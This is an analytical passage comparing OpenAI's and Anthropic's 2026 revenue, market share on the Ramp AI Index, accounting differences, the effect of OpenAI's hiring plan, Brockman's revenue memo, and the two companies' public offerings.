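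EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November, unchanged from two months earlier. If OpenAI's target was also annualized, it was about $62 billion. A spokesperson replied that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). That doesn't answer the Journal's report, which was about October and November.

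Revenue for the first three quarters totals about $22.4 billion, including an implied $5.7 billion for the first. A fourth quarter at the $50 billion annual rate would add $12.5 billion, for a full-year total of about $35 billion. OpenAI expects the same total for 2026, according to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO前弃用户指标 全力以收入为北极星* (2026), so it does not seem to be counting on a late recovery. It expects three times as much in 2027, $105 billion.

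### Anthropic over the same months

Anthropic's quarterly figures are more reliable because the company had to disclose them before selling shares. The second- and third-quarter figures below come from the amended prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The first-quarter figures for both companies are calculated from their reported growth rates.

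| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a multiple of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7bn | $4.8bn | 0.8 |
| Second | $6.7bn | $11.6bn | 1.7 |
| Third | $10bn | $17.0bn | 1.7 |

Anthropic's annualized revenue probably passed OpenAI's within about two weeks of the Financial Times report, before the hiring plan could have had any effect. OpenAI's was about $24 billion in early 2026. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to above $30 billion on 6 April, according to the company's own statements, collected in a forum thread by meetpateltech, *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reached $47 billion by May.

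In the third quarter Anthropic grew 47% and OpenAI nearly 50%. OpenAI had stopped falling further behind in percentage terms, but the dollar gap between the two companies widened from $4.9 billion to $7 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a run of models that users disliked, the Fable model's rules on retaining customer data, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts and contractual discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52%, so lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown from 144%.

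According to Sacra, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI has reported more than a million business customers in total but has not given a comparable count of large ones.

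### Gross and net revenue

The two companies count some sales differently. A business can buy Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which keeps part of the payment. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that Anthropic records these sales gross, counting everything the customer pays. Dina notes that OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

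Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20. Either company would be left with $80, but Anthropic would report revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while OpenAI would report revenue of $80 if it sold on net terms.

This accounting exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but Anthropic would probably be ahead without it. Even if every Anthropic sale went through a partner that kept 20%, its net third-quarter revenue would be $13.6 billion, still more than a third above OpenAI's. The 20% figure is illustrative, and comparing both companies' gross revenue would add an unknown amount to OpenAI's total. The method affects growth rates less, provided the share of sales going through partners stays fairly steady.

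### The Ramp AI Index from April to October

In March OpenAI still led on the Ramp AI Index, though Anthropic was gaining about six percentage points a month. Anthropic has since taken and kept the lead, but it is no longer gaining rapidly.

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 35.2% | 30.6% | −4.6 |
| May | 39% | 41% | 2 |
| July | almost 40% | almost 44% | about 4 |
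| September | 40.6% | 43.7% | 3.1 |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 4.2 |

The May and July figures come from *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), and the October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). The September figures are the October figures minus the changes reported for October.

Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) dates Anthropic taking the lead to April and Сизов dates it to May, perhaps because Ramp publishes each month's data in the following month. Сизов's headline, which translates as "OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic among business users", is wrong about the number of customers. The article reports that OpenAI was growing faster in the third quarter, not that it had regained the lead.

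Ramp changed its method in June, so the March row is only roughly comparable with the later ones. Its sample also grew from more than 50,000 businesses to more than 85,000 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Some of OpenAI's rise from 35% to 39% may come from these changes rather than from new customers. OpenAI's earlier objection about the largest contracts still applies, but the revenue in Anthropic's prospectus now provides separate evidence of Anthropic's lead.

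Customer counts also matter less than they did in March, because spending is so concentrated. Kharazian reports that 1% of the businesses on Ramp account for 80% of the two companies' revenue from Ramp customers. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm overall. In October, spending on tokens among all Ramp customers rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Both increases were small, and OpenAI's share of customers did not grow.

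OpenAI and Anthropic also faced a new competitor in SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian expects a three-way contest that pushes prices down further.

### How much hiring could explain

Most of OpenAI's third-quarter growth came from business customers, whom the hiring plan was meant to win. Business revenue doubled in the quarter, and total annualized revenue rose by about $17 billion. If annualized revenue was about $33 billion at the end of June and businesses supplied 40% of it, as they did in March, the doubling added about $13 billion. Businesses would then have supplied just over half of revenue by September, a share OpenAI had expected them to reach by the end of the year.

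New staff could have contributed only after several delays. The times here are rough assumptions:

1. A recruit who accepts an offer takes one or two months to leave the old job and start.
2. A salesperson needs two or three months to learn the products and take over a group of customers.
3. A large company takes three to nine months to approve a big contract.

Someone whom OpenAI offered a job on 21 March would therefore start bringing in large contracts between late September 2026 and May 2027. Sales to small firms can be much faster. A forward deployed engineer working with an existing customer can skip the third step, but the work itself takes time. Morgan Stanley's pilot alone lasted about six months.

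Even if OpenAI was exactly on course for 8,000 people, it would have added only about 1,240 by the end of June, and they would have been there an average of seven weeks. Average annualized revenue rose by about $13 billion from the second quarter to the third. If a third of the new hires, about 400, worked in sales or with customers, each would have had to bring in $33 million to account for the whole rise. If each brought in $1.9 million, the amount estimated earlier that a forward deployed engineer must generate to cover their pay and stock, together they would account for about 6% of it.

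New models and coding tools explain OpenAI's growth much better than the hiring does. Brockman said growth was slow in the first half and picked up after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, helped by its coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an application for office tasks. As OpenAI's president, he has an interest in crediting its products, but his account has outside support. Kharazian said in August that developers were increasingly choosing Sol, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and data rules. Revenue also jumped the month after Sol's release. New employees could have helped with the launch, but those who joined after March had little time to help build the model.

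Bloomberg also credits aggressive price cuts. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and left Sol's price unchanged. These cuts came too late to cause July's growth, though they may have attracted customers in August and September. After an 80% cut, customers must use five times as much of Luna for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from it.

Falling prices probably help explain the autumn stall too. The average price of a million tokens on Ramp fell by 21% in a month, so usage had to rise by 27% to keep revenue level. Ramp's economist had already warned in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) that cheaper models threatened both companies' sales to businesses.

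Anthropic's shortage of computing may have helped OpenAI in the summer. Anthropic was already limiting its customers' use of Claude in March, and by the third quarter it was buying extra computing on short contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Some customers who couldn't use Claude as much as they wanted may have given more work to OpenAI, though nobody has published figures showing this. Advertising adds to OpenAI's total revenue but can't explain why its sales to businesses grew faster than the total.

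OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, by which time the first people hired under the plan should have started to affect sales. The revenue figures so far therefore show no benefit from the plan. This doesn't show that the hiring was a mistake, because many large contracts would still have been under discussion and the sales team had changed its leader in August.

### The December revenue instruction

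On 3 December, Brockman told staff in a memo that revenue would replace weekly users as OpenAI's most important measure, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. The account comes from Bloomberg, which had seen the memo. The Journal published its report on the missed target the same day.

Brockman's measure is "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to money that will arrive later. At a discount rate of 20% a year, for example, $100 expected in six months counts as $91 today, and $100 expected in two years counts as $69. Employees are to consider a project's effect on revenue before they start it, and most projects should look about six months ahead, because "two years is an eternity in AI". The exceptions are long-term work such as drug development, and keeping OpenAI's reasoning models among the best available.

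OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in December, of whom 100 million paid, and a person familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that it still meant to add more. But Brockman called such numbers "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue".

None of the reported passages mentions headcount, but a six-month horizon would favour some recruits over others. Someone who sells advertising or subscriptions to small businesses can bring in money within six months, while a salesperson who pursues large companies often can't. Forward deployed engineers fall in between, since those who work with existing customers can increase usage sooner. If managers apply the instruction strictly, OpenAI may hire fewer of the people who win and support its largest customers, even though those customers probably supply most of its business revenue.

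Brockman also stressed using OpenAI's computers more efficiently, because the capacity saved can serve paying customers. That is a reason to hire engineers who make models cheaper to run, but it may also mean that OpenAI will spend any spare money on computing before hiring.

### The two public offerings

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed to go public, and OpenAI did the same a week later. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. OpenAI aims to list in the first half of 2027 and wants its finances in better shape by then. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Brockman telling staff to "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business".

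Constantin reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors had paid in $11 billion of the $20 billion by 6 November, according to Deutscher. In the autumn OpenAI had been seeking more money at a higher valuation.

Anthropic's listing gives investors a price to compare with OpenAI's. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, or 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI looked more expensive at $1.25 trillion, or 31 times its own. By 4 December, Fortune reported, Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price, which raises its multiple to about 32, just above OpenAI's.

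OpenAI compares less well on profitability. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15%, while OpenAI's was −109%, an adjusted loss of $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. Each company chooses what to exclude from its adjusted figures, and Anthropic excludes stock pay and some charitable charges, but these choices are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Before adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million.

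Hiring fewer people would do little to close the gap. In the middle case estimated earlier, 3,500 additional employees cost about $450 million a quarter in cash. Cancelling the whole plan would have reduced OpenAI's $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss by about 4%. Computing costs and sales will matter far more to investors.

Investors may still ask why OpenAI needs so many people. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and annualized third-quarter revenue of $12.8 million per employee. OpenAI's figure was about $7.3 million if its headcount had kept growing at its old pace, and $5.8 million if it was on course for 8,000 staff. Some of the difference comes from accounting, and OpenAI also has to run a consumer service with more than a billion users.

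Measured by its revenue per employee in March, however, OpenAI can afford the staff it planned. Matching that level with 8,000 people required annualized revenue of about $43 billion, and OpenAI had $50 billion by September. Its forecast of $105 billion for 2027 would support almost 20,000 employees at the March level. OpenAI would need only about 8,200 people to earn that much if it could match Anthropic's revenue per employee.
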